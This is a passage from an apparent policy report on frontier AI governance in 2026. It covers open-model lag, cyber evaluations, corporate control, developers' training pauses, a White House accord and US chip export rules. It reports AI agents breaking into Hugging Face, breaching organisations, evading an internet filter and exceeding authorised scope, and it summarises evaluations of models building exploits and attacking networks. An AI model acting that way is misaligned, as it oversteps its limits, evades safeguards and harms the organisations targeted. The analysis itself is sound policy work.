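| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 175 days |
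| UK AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The lag changes even when nobody releases a model. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind because no better open model had come out in the month after its release. It was the leading open model that day, and Ergo was the leading American open model.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. The Decoder suspects that CAISI has a political agenda and notes that the gap between American and Chinese models has stayed roughly constant on Artificial Analysis's index, whereas CAISI sees it widening. But public benchmarks may overstate how well open models perform. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* compared results on public benchmarks with results on entirely separate private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor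 of two. Part of that difference could come from outside companies hosting the open models badly, although the post says that several of the testers chose their hosts carefully.

All these figures also count from the day a closed model went on sale. Raschka observes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept to themselves. Four months is a reasonable estimate of the general lag behind what customers can buy, but the lag behind what developers have is longer, and outsiders cannot measure it.

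The gap between open and closed models has narrowed on cyber tasks. UK AISI found that open models released between January and September 2025 lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months. In the newer tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and on longer simulated attacks it matched one released just under seven months earlier. Open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far as the others.

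UK AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3 together and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They first gave it 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measured how far it got towards turning each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target's machine, while the strongest closed models achieved it in an average of 20 of the 41 cases.

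Evaluators then had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

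The assessment probably overstates the danger from Kimi K3 to a well-run company, since the simulated network had no active defenders and did not penalise the attacker for setting off alarms. The comparison also favours the American models, because the testers switched off safeguards that the public versions have on. Four publicly available closed models had completed the attack before Kimi K3 did, but their developers could withdraw them, while Moonshot could not withdraw Kimi K3 after July. The two institutes could test the model but had no power to delay a Chinese company's release.

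The institutes' reassurance about serious exploits held for open models as a group for only a few months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October test in which GLM-5.3 built one-click attacks on six versions of Firefox by working backwards from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost about $1,000. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April because the model could build such attacks on its own, and trusted defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in the interval, according to Fasano and colleagues. Withholding a closed model can therefore give defenders a head start of about half a year.

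### The people who can build the next one

Even an open release leaves out most of the information needed to build the model. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, and none included the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. People who download the weights can still train the model further. Cursor, which makes programming tools, built its own coding model on top of a Chinese open-weight one. To do this, it had to know how to modify a model, which is much easier than training one from scratch.

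Companies employ nearly everyone who has built a frontier model. They built almost all the models in Epoch AI's index, which lists Tsinghua University, unusually, as Z.ai's partner on GLM-4.6. Governments have experts too, but mainly in testing models. UK AISI has tested frontier models since 2023, and its staff can get a model to attack a network and judge how well it did. This takes skill and gives the British government independent knowledge of what the models can do, but it does not give the government a team that has trained one.

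Much of what the builders know is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't fully write down. An engineer who has watched many training runs fail may recognise the early signs of trouble without being able to state a rule for it. Other knowledge is recorded in documents or code but spread across many places. RAND's report on protecting algorithmic insights (the ideas and methods behind a model) concludes that this spread makes them harder to protect than weights. It identifies 44 ways to get at them and proposes five security levels like those for weights. RAND does not consider the problem hopeless, since the measures at the lower levels resemble good practice that most developers may already follow. But a company can't secure an employee's memory the way it can secure a file. Employees can also take documents with them. The speaker in *Security* recalled an engineer who took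 more than 500 documents on chip design from Google.

Staff also take their knowledge with them when they change employers or start companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, later founded Thinking Machines, which now releases open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a Google memo, leaked in 2023, whose author thought that no developer had a "moat", meaning a lasting advantage over competitors. If that is right, no single firm owns the know-how. A government would find it hard to stop this knowledge from spreading, but it could recruit from several companies. It would have to outbid them, and they already spend heavily on research staff.

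Immigration law is the host state's strongest power over people. The state can refuse a researcher a visa or limit what a foreign employee may work on, as the June order did when it barred Anthropic's foreign staff from the company's best models. It can do this within days, even if everyone else objects. This gives the state some power to stop a developer but very little power to build models itself, because a researcher who is refused a visa does not go to work for the government. She goes to another country, perhaps to a competitor, and the loss falls on the developers whose lead the government wants to preserve.

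Countries without a leading developer are worse off, since their best researchers have reasons to leave. Woodward and Rogoyski think such states can control the running of models on their own territory, but cannot train models at the leaders' pace or control where skilled people work.

### Would the weights and the building be enough?

A government with a leading developer's weights and data centres but none of its researchers would hold frontier AI capability for a while. It could run the model from the first day if it kept the technicians, and it could decide who else might use it. With a modest team, it could also adapt the model to its own purposes.

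The lag of open models gives a rough idea of how long the government's advantage would last. If open models trail closed ones by four months, then after four months anyone can download a model about as good as the government's. For cyber attacks, the advantage would last six or seven months. An unreleased model like Anthropic's Model 2 would stay ahead for longer, because other developers would first have to match it. After that, the government would still have a great deal of valuable computing power, but its model would be no better than one available for free.

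Researchers might agree to work for a government, since it can pay well, some would feel a duty to help, and few other employers could offer as many chips. But this would depend on their consent, and the test of control is what the government could get over their objection. Even a law against resigning might not secure their full effort, because managers can see whether a researcher comes to work but not whether she is offering her best ideas, the sort of effort that Grossman and Hart assumed no contract could specify. A state with the weights and the building would therefore hold the capability to run a model but not to build the next one, at least as long as people do the research.

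### When models do the research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all said that their models are speeding up their research, according to The Decoder. How much this reduces the need for people is harder to establish. Anthropic has an internal test of how well a model can substitute for its researchers. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) gives the scores from the August report as 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the newer Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. A score of 62.8% does not mean that Anthropic could do without 62.8% of its researchers, and Mythos 5 scored lower than its predecessor. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

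Anthropic's February report relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. METR's earlier research also showed that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The survey covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so METR's criticism does not apply to Anthropic's later tests.

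In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate it would grow 4,096-fold in a year, so the trend cannot last long. The estimate measures how much work researchers hand to the agents, and they may discard much of what comes back. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as drafting short research articles, and found that they could "not yet" replace its staff. Epoch AI studies the industry and doesn't train frontier models, so this result is only indirect evidence about developers.

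The most likely change for now is that developers will need fewer people to carry out experiments and will depend more on the few with good judgement. Agents can write code and run experiments, which used to take up much of an engineer's day, but people still have to decide which questions are worth the computing power and whether a result is real. Each of those few people could then do more damage by leaving, but a government that wanted to build its own model would also have to persuade far fewer people to join it.

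Further automation of AI research would strengthen whoever has the weights and the chips. A thief who copied a model capable of research could use it to do some of the work of the developer's staff. A government that controlled the data center could use the model to improve its own copy, which would then become outdated more slowly. Evidence from 2026 suggests that the government would still need researchers to direct this work.

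## Who decides what is trained and released?

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most capable model, on 30 September 2026. According to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, the company released it only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts and voluntarily gave the US government early access. Outsiders could look at the model at several points between planning and release, but Google did not ordinarily need a government's permission at any of them.

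### From the plan to the public

A company must secure computing power before it can start a training run. Google's management can reassign chips from other uses, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic may have to rent more.

AI developers do not have to tell the US federal government what they plan to train. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required them to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

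During training, the developer's staff test intermediate versions and decide whether to continue, change course or stop. They may invite outsiders to test the model before release. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute does this testing with leading developers on a voluntary basis. The developer then decides whether to use the finished model internally, show it to selected partners or sell it.

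Google chose a gradual release for Argon. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet* reported that wider access would wait until US agencies and a small group of partners had finished testing. Google would then offer the model to paying API users and subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, and later to other paying customers, probably in a weaker form. Argon was still under evaluation some weeks after the announcement, when Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's share prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

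The table sets out the position of a large American developer. It includes state reporting laws and the voluntary federal framework of June 2026.

| Step | Outsiders with a right to know | Outsiders who may test | Outsiders who must consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the run | No federal body | None | A cloud company, if the developer needs more rented chips |
| Training and internal use | State authorities, about certain risks and incidents | Evaluators whom the developer invites | None |
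| Release to selected partners | State authorities, about certain incidents | US agencies, if the developer agrees | None, unless an export licence applies |
| Public release | The public, through reports that state law requires | Agencies and partners that already have access | None, unless an export licence applies |

### The thirty days before release

The federal framework began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had invited leading AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer's other partners received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*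 (2026). The signed order allows up to 30 days.

The president rejects "overly burdensome regulation" in the first section of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to design, among other things, a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber attacks and similar tasks. A model that scores above a set threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Because the test concerns cyber abilities, a model could be dangerous in biology and still fall outside the definition.

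The other was a voluntary procedure for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. The timing of this period depends on the release to partners rather than the public release. The period never begins for a developer that keeps a model for its own staff, as Anthropic was doing with Model 2.

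Under section 3(c), this procedure does not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance for developing or releasing a model. An agency that found a serious danger on the thirtieth day could warn the developer, but it would need authority under another law to stop the release.

The administration completed the framework at the start of August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that rogue AI agents had breached companies only weeks earlier. The White House still hadn't published the framework by 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. Ropes & Gray had already warned that developers might not know in advance whether a model would meet the classified threshold, and that the public would have no chance to comment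 on the criteria.

The order does not penalize developers for staying out, but Levi and colleagues expect that those who do might find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or become trusted partners for other developers' models. Ropes & Gray adds that courts and customers may come to treat a voluntary practice as the standard of care once most of the industry follows it.

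### Who can overrule the chief executive?

The chief executive and senior staff, not shareholders, decide what to train and release. The board can dismiss the chief executive, and whoever elects the board can replace its members. The people above the chief executive can therefore usually stop a release only indirectly, and doing so may take longer than the release itself.

At Meta, these roles largely belong to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. He controls more than half of the votes although he owns less than 15% of the shares, according to the business reporter Cory Weinberg. SpaceX, the parent of xAI, gave Elon Musk shares with extra votes before it sold shares to the public in June 2026. Google belongs to Alphabet, whose co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin held just over half of the votes in 2025 through shares that carry ten votes each. They can replace the board, but Sundar Pichai,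 who isn't a founder, runs both companies.

Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has had the right to appoint and remove the directors of the company that trains OpenAI's models, although it came out of the restructuring with only about a quarter of the shares. Delaware's attorney general reviewed the change and secured a commitment that the foundation's safety and security committee could halt the release of a model, which is a more direct power than electing directors. However, the committee is part of OpenAI's own structure, and at the time of the restructuring almost the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company.

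Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. It is a public benefit corporation, a form that lets directors weigh a public mission against profit but, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains, doesn't make them accountable to the public. The company therefore created a trust of five people with no financial stake in the company. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, in which the trustees could elect a gradually increasing number of directors.

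In October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for a planned sale of shares to the public. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* gives the main classes of shares:

| Class | Holder | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One vote per share |
| F (a single share) | A company whose members are initially the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on most matters |
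| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a narrow set of issues |
| N | Mostly strategic partners | None, except where the law requires it |

If the chief executive wanted to go ahead with a release that the trustees thought was reckless, the trustees could not cancel it themselves. They could urge the directors they had elected to intervene, then replace any who refused. The founders alone could not outvote the trustees, because the trust has its own right to choose those directors. But on Zvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

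The balance changes if the founders leave. Once the number of founders at Anthropic has been below three for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' and employees' special shares disappear. Zvi concludes that the trust would then run Anthropic, but he sees it as a body for good corporate governance more than for AI safety. The handover would take about a year and a half, long enough for several generations of models to be released and replaced.

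Google and Amazon hold Anthropic's non-voting class N shares, so they can't vote to change its training plans, although they rent it the computers it uses for training.

### What the pauses of 2026 show

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work in the second half of 2026.

| Decision | What preceded it | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI halted some training of its latest models for two weeks | Its agents broke into Hugging Face in July | OpenAI announced it on 18 August |
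| Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Its models breached three organisations during badly configured tests | Anthropic described it in a post on 31 August |
| OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training got around an internet filter on 20 September | OpenAI reported it by 25 September |
| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | *The Wall Street Journal* reported it on 28 September |

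The companies made these decisions themselves, and no government is known to have ordered any of them. It is less clear which people inside OpenAI made them, or whether the foundation's safety committee took part. It is also unclear what either company told officials in private, and when.

The August halt covered only the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepared models for customers. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. The company chose which work to stop, how long to stop it and what to release. In September, it again set the condition for restarting and needed no outside body's agreement. It said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

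The September pause is the hardest of the four to interpret. OpenAI's report tied it to the agent that evaded the filter, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. If the AP is right, officials had an obvious reason to demand a halt, and OpenAI may have paused partly to avoid such a demand.

A long pause would be expensive. Zvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic owes about $450 billion under cloud contracts lasting seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. If spread evenly, that is roughly $2 billion every two weeks, whether or not the chips are in use. Anthropic could recover part of the cost by moving idle chips to paying customers, so a short halt to some training is affordable. Falling behind competitors may matter more. According to Zvi, Anthropic's prospectus makes clear that the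 company will admit embedded outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, the day before Google announced Argon, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the accord created no new regulatory requirements.

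The one-page text, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) summarises, commits each company to four layers of control:

- monitoring of its models in training and in use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for attempts to enter computer systems in unintended ways
- an internal team to check that this monitoring works
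- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to receive their findings and make sure that staff fix any problems

Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor or common method of testing, though the companies agreed to meet and develop standards. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and at Meta, Zuckerberg's votes can decide who sits on that board. The arrangement could give directors better information about a dangerous model, but they would still need to be willing to act on it.

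For two months the accord had no timetable. On 3 December officials met the signatories and set one, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the January date. Outsiders now have specific deadlines to check, but the commitments are voluntary and a company that missed one would not be breaking the law.

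The officials at that meeting belonged to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had announced on 4 October. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Three other officials lead it with him: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), so its members must rely on the powers of their own agencies.

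The Force held its first meeting on 15 October and set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Michael's committee is to work out how developers should warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). The White House established the group for 120 days, which would end in mid-February 2027 if counted from that meeting. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its warning to developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

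Clayton had already given instructions to Anthropic, whose agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports an interview in which he recalled telling the company to help the affected bodies, patch their systems and prevent a repetition. He didn't cite a law requiring this in the remarks MeriTalk quotes, but he told CNBC that the government would pursue wrongdoing through the FTC or the Justice Department.

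### Duties to report and duties to ask

Almost all American rules made for frontier AI require developers to report what they are doing or what has gone wrong. Such rules leave decisions about training and release with the developer, whereas a requirement to get permission would give someone else a veto. The binding rules come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier developers.

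California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The June order places no such duty on a developer that doesn't plan to release a model.

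New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither law requires a developer to ask the state before starting a training run or releasing a model.

California's law does constrain release indirectly, by requiring large developers to follow their own published frameworks. If a company promises not to release a model above some level of danger and then releases one, the state can sue. But the company writes that promise and can revise it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic would take in about every eight minutes at the revenue Zvi gives for the third quarter of 2026, $16.8 billion. Bad publicity and lawsuits from people harmed by a model would probably deter a company more than the fine.

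The federal government may also try to remove these state duties. Ropes & Gray notes that in December 2025 Trump directed agencies to challenge state AI regulation, and that the White House proposed a single national standard three months later. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, places binding duties on providers of general-purpose models.

At the federal level, the Force may recommend making voluntary notices a legal duty. Its charter reportedly proposes examining whether developers should have to tell the government about breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that Congress had not authorised the initiative. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that Clayton might also let the industry create a self-regulatory organisation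 to set safety and security standards. Such a body could require its members to get approval before a release, but only if the companies or the state gave it that power.

### Free choice or anticipation?

One reading of this record is that firms decide freely. They chose what to train, stopped when their own systems misbehaved, and restarted on their own terms. Officials asked for access and accepted a shorter period than they first wanted. Anthropic also restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months before the president signed the June order, so a developer may withhold a dangerous model without being asked to under a federal framework.

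The other reading is that firms decide while expecting the state to act, which gives them good reason to adopt mild rules early. Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any licensing power, the administration used export law to force Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. Every developer that has offered the government early access since then has known this. The accord's signatories also acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

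The second reading fits release better than training. A developer planning a release must now allow time for government testing and consider what officials might do if it refuses testing. Google's announcement of Argon is consistent with that pressure, although Google also had commercial reasons to keep a powerful hacking tool from criminals. But officials have no general right to hear about a training run before it starts, and the pauses in training followed failures that would have worried a developer's customers and staff anyway. Fear of regulation may have made those pauses longer or more public, but the companies' behaviour alone doesn't show whether it did.

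A developer refusing the government access to a covered model and releasing it anyway would give better evidence of whether the framework is voluntary. If officials did nothing, the framework would be voluntary in practice as well as on paper. If they responded with an export order or the loss of federal contracts, developers would in practice need permission to release models, whatever section 3(c) provides.

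## How much control do governments gain from chip supply and export rules?

Most chips that train frontier models cross several borders between the factory and the data centre. Each government along the way can demand an export licence. The United States has used this power more than any other country, mostly against China, and its rules also apply to chips that no American company made or shipped.

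### From the Dutch machine to the data centre

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC uses these machines in Taiwan to make the chips that Nvidia designs in California, then packages the chips with fast memory, mostly from South Korea. Other firms build the finished processors into servers and ship them to data centres around the world.

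| Step | Leading companies | State with direct jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | South Korea |
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States |
| Data centre | Amazon, Google and many others | The state where the building stands |

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an extreme ultraviolet machine to a Chinese customer, but it let the licence lapse in 2019 under American pressure, and ASML never shipped the machine. Chinese factories therefore make their most advanced chips on older equipment, with more steps and more waste. Withholding such a licence works slowly because factories keep the machines they already have. Taiwan could stop deliveries of finished chips within days, but it would be shutting down its own most important industry.

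The United States can't easily restrict China's access to chip-making equipment alone, because Dutch or Japanese suppliers could sell Chinese factories much of what American firms may not. A proposed amendment on the House Rules Committee's website (2026) would require federal agencies to report on, among other things, American equipment controls that allied supplier countries do not match.

### How American law follows a chip abroad

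The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. Suppose a designer in Shenzhen orders an AI chip from a factory in Taiwan. The rule covers the chip if it is powerful enough to be on the US control list and if either the chip or the factory's major equipment is the "direct product" of certain American software or technology. Advanced factories rely on American design software and machines, so an AI chip almost always meets the second condition. If both conditions are met, the factory needs a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to deliver the chip to a restricted buyer, even though neither party is American and the chip never enters the United States.

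In 2023 BIS tied this rule to the buyer's nationality as well as the destination. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that a controlled chip needed a licence anywhere in the world if it was for a company whose ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule now applies to destinations worldwide. A chip also stays under American jurisdiction after it is built into a foreign board or server, according to a summary in the National Law Review (2026).

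Foreign companies obey the rule because the US government can fine them, prosecute their staff or cut them off from American tools and customers. In 2020 the United States applied a version of it to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, one of its largest customers. The last shipments came about four months after the announcement. Taiwan's government had not asked TSMC to stop. Both companies stood to gain from continuing the trade, so this counts as control over objection.

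BIS added two more foreign direct product rules in December 2024, along with controls on high-bandwidth memory. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024) described the aims as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its effort to build its own chip industry.

### The rules from 2022 to mid-2026

The United States first restricted advanced AI chips for China in October 2022. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a limit on performance density, a chip's computing power relative to its size, to stop buyers from building a powerful system out of many small chips.

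The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have covered the whole world. It would have let eighteen close allies import chips fairly freely and set national caps for most other countries (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the rule would make it hard for competitors to use "smuggling and remote access" (Fortune, 2025). Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, but shortly before that date the new administration told its officials not to enforce it.

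In January 2026 the administration loosened the controls on some chips. BIS had presumed that it would refuse licences to send Nvidia's H200 to China, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips up to about the H200's level. An exporter has to show, among other things, that American customers will not wait longer for their orders and that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment. Most of these chips come from Taiwan and so have to be imported for testing, and EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* (2026) notes that a new 25% tariff lets the government collect a premium on each sale.

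The January rule also caps sales of a product to China at half the number shipped for use in the United States, which is a high limit. Analysts cited by the Council on Foreign Relations estimate that Nvidia had sold around 2 million H200s to American customers, which would allow a million for China. An H200 performs as many operations per second as an H100, and Chinese companies owned roughly a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Using the full allowance would have about doubled that stock.

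The administration tightened the rules again on 31 May, when BIS published guidance on the overseas units of Chinese companies. A Chinese firm that could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell processors at home might have bought them through a subsidiary in Malaysia. Quartz (2026) quotes a BIS spokesperson as saying that the guidance merely clarified licence requirements "in place since 2023", and the text of the 2023 rule supports this. But Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought that Chinese companies had been buying the chips "very likely at scale", according to Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*. The government's announcement that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule had left companies unsure which older requirements still applied. So for a year the government may have had the legal power to stop these sales without using it.

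### What changed on 19 November

Chinese companies also rented chips that other firms owned. BIS had long advised that export law did not cover this, since a cloud company ships nothing to its customer. An interim final rule, which takes effect before public comment, changed this on 19 November 2026.

Anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, now needs a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that gives Chinese or other embargoed companies more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement also applies when a data centre changes how it uses chips it already has. Operators that served such customers before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence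 or "face future export restrictions".

The rule exempts systems that only rank or recommend products and content, if the exporter reports the arrangement. A Chinese video app can keep using rented chips to choose clips for its viewers, but it cannot use them above the threshold to train a model that generates clips.

Besides the control on data centres, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk of diversion to China. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved entities. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made by TSMC or Samsung.

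BIS went further in its explanation of the rule, arguing that the 2023 controls had always covered Chinese companies that remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advised companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves. *Controls In The Cloud* calls this an "expansive 'clarification'". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) doubts that existing law lets BIS regulate a foreign company's rental service. BIS had supported a bill to give it that power, the Remote Access Security Act, but Congress has not passed it. A court might therefore strike down part of the rule, though few data-centre operators would risk their supply of Nvidia chips by suing.

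The export rule does not cover chips inside the United States because nobody has exported them. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* points out that Chinese companies can still lease data centres in the United States.

### How much is 12 million TPP?

The threshold for remote access is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which BIS uses to compare chips. A chip's TPP is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps it can perform per second, in trillions, times the length in bits of the numbers it handles:

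TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

Nvidia gives the H100's speed for 8-bit numbers as about 1,979 trillion operations per second. It already counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, so the TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. For 16-bit numbers the chip is half as fast and the bit length is twice as great, which gives the same result. (Nvidia also advertises a speed of 3,958 trillion, which is possible only when many of the numbers are zero.)

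Dividing the limit of 12,000,000 by 15,832 per H100 gives 757.96, so a data centre can offer these customers up to 757 H100s without a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 system are enough to exceed the limit.

The table compares the threshold with larger amounts of computing power. The last column shows how long each would take to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations if the chips ran at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed. California's main duties on developers begin at that amount of training.

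| | H100-equivalents | TPP | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 threshold | 758 | 12 million | 10.6 years |
| Diffusion Rule's yearly exemption per buyer | 1,699 | 26.9 million | 4.7 years |
| Usual frontier cluster in 2026 | 100,000 | 1.58 billion | 29 days |
| Colossus, March 2025 | 200,000 | 3.17 billion | 15 days |

A frontier cluster is about 132 times the size of the threshold, so no developer could hide a frontier training run below it. Companies have more room to run models below the threshold. Mozilla lists a minimum of 64 chips for each copy of Kimi K3, so a Chinese company with 757 chips could run eleven copies, or adapt a smaller model. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider sending BIS comments on the threshold and on how it counts linked data centres together.

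Nvidia's own limit, set earlier in November, was much looser. It told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. An operator with 100,000 chips could have rented 49,000 of them to Chinese customers under that limit, about 65 times as many as the government allowed a few weeks later.

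### What the controls have done to Chinese developers

Chinese companies owned roughly 7–13% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and smugglers seem to have supplied a large part of it. Export controls probably explain part of this low share, because these companies have gone to great trouble to get more computing power. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* cites an industry source who told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may also have reached Chinese-linked entities abroad before the May guidance.

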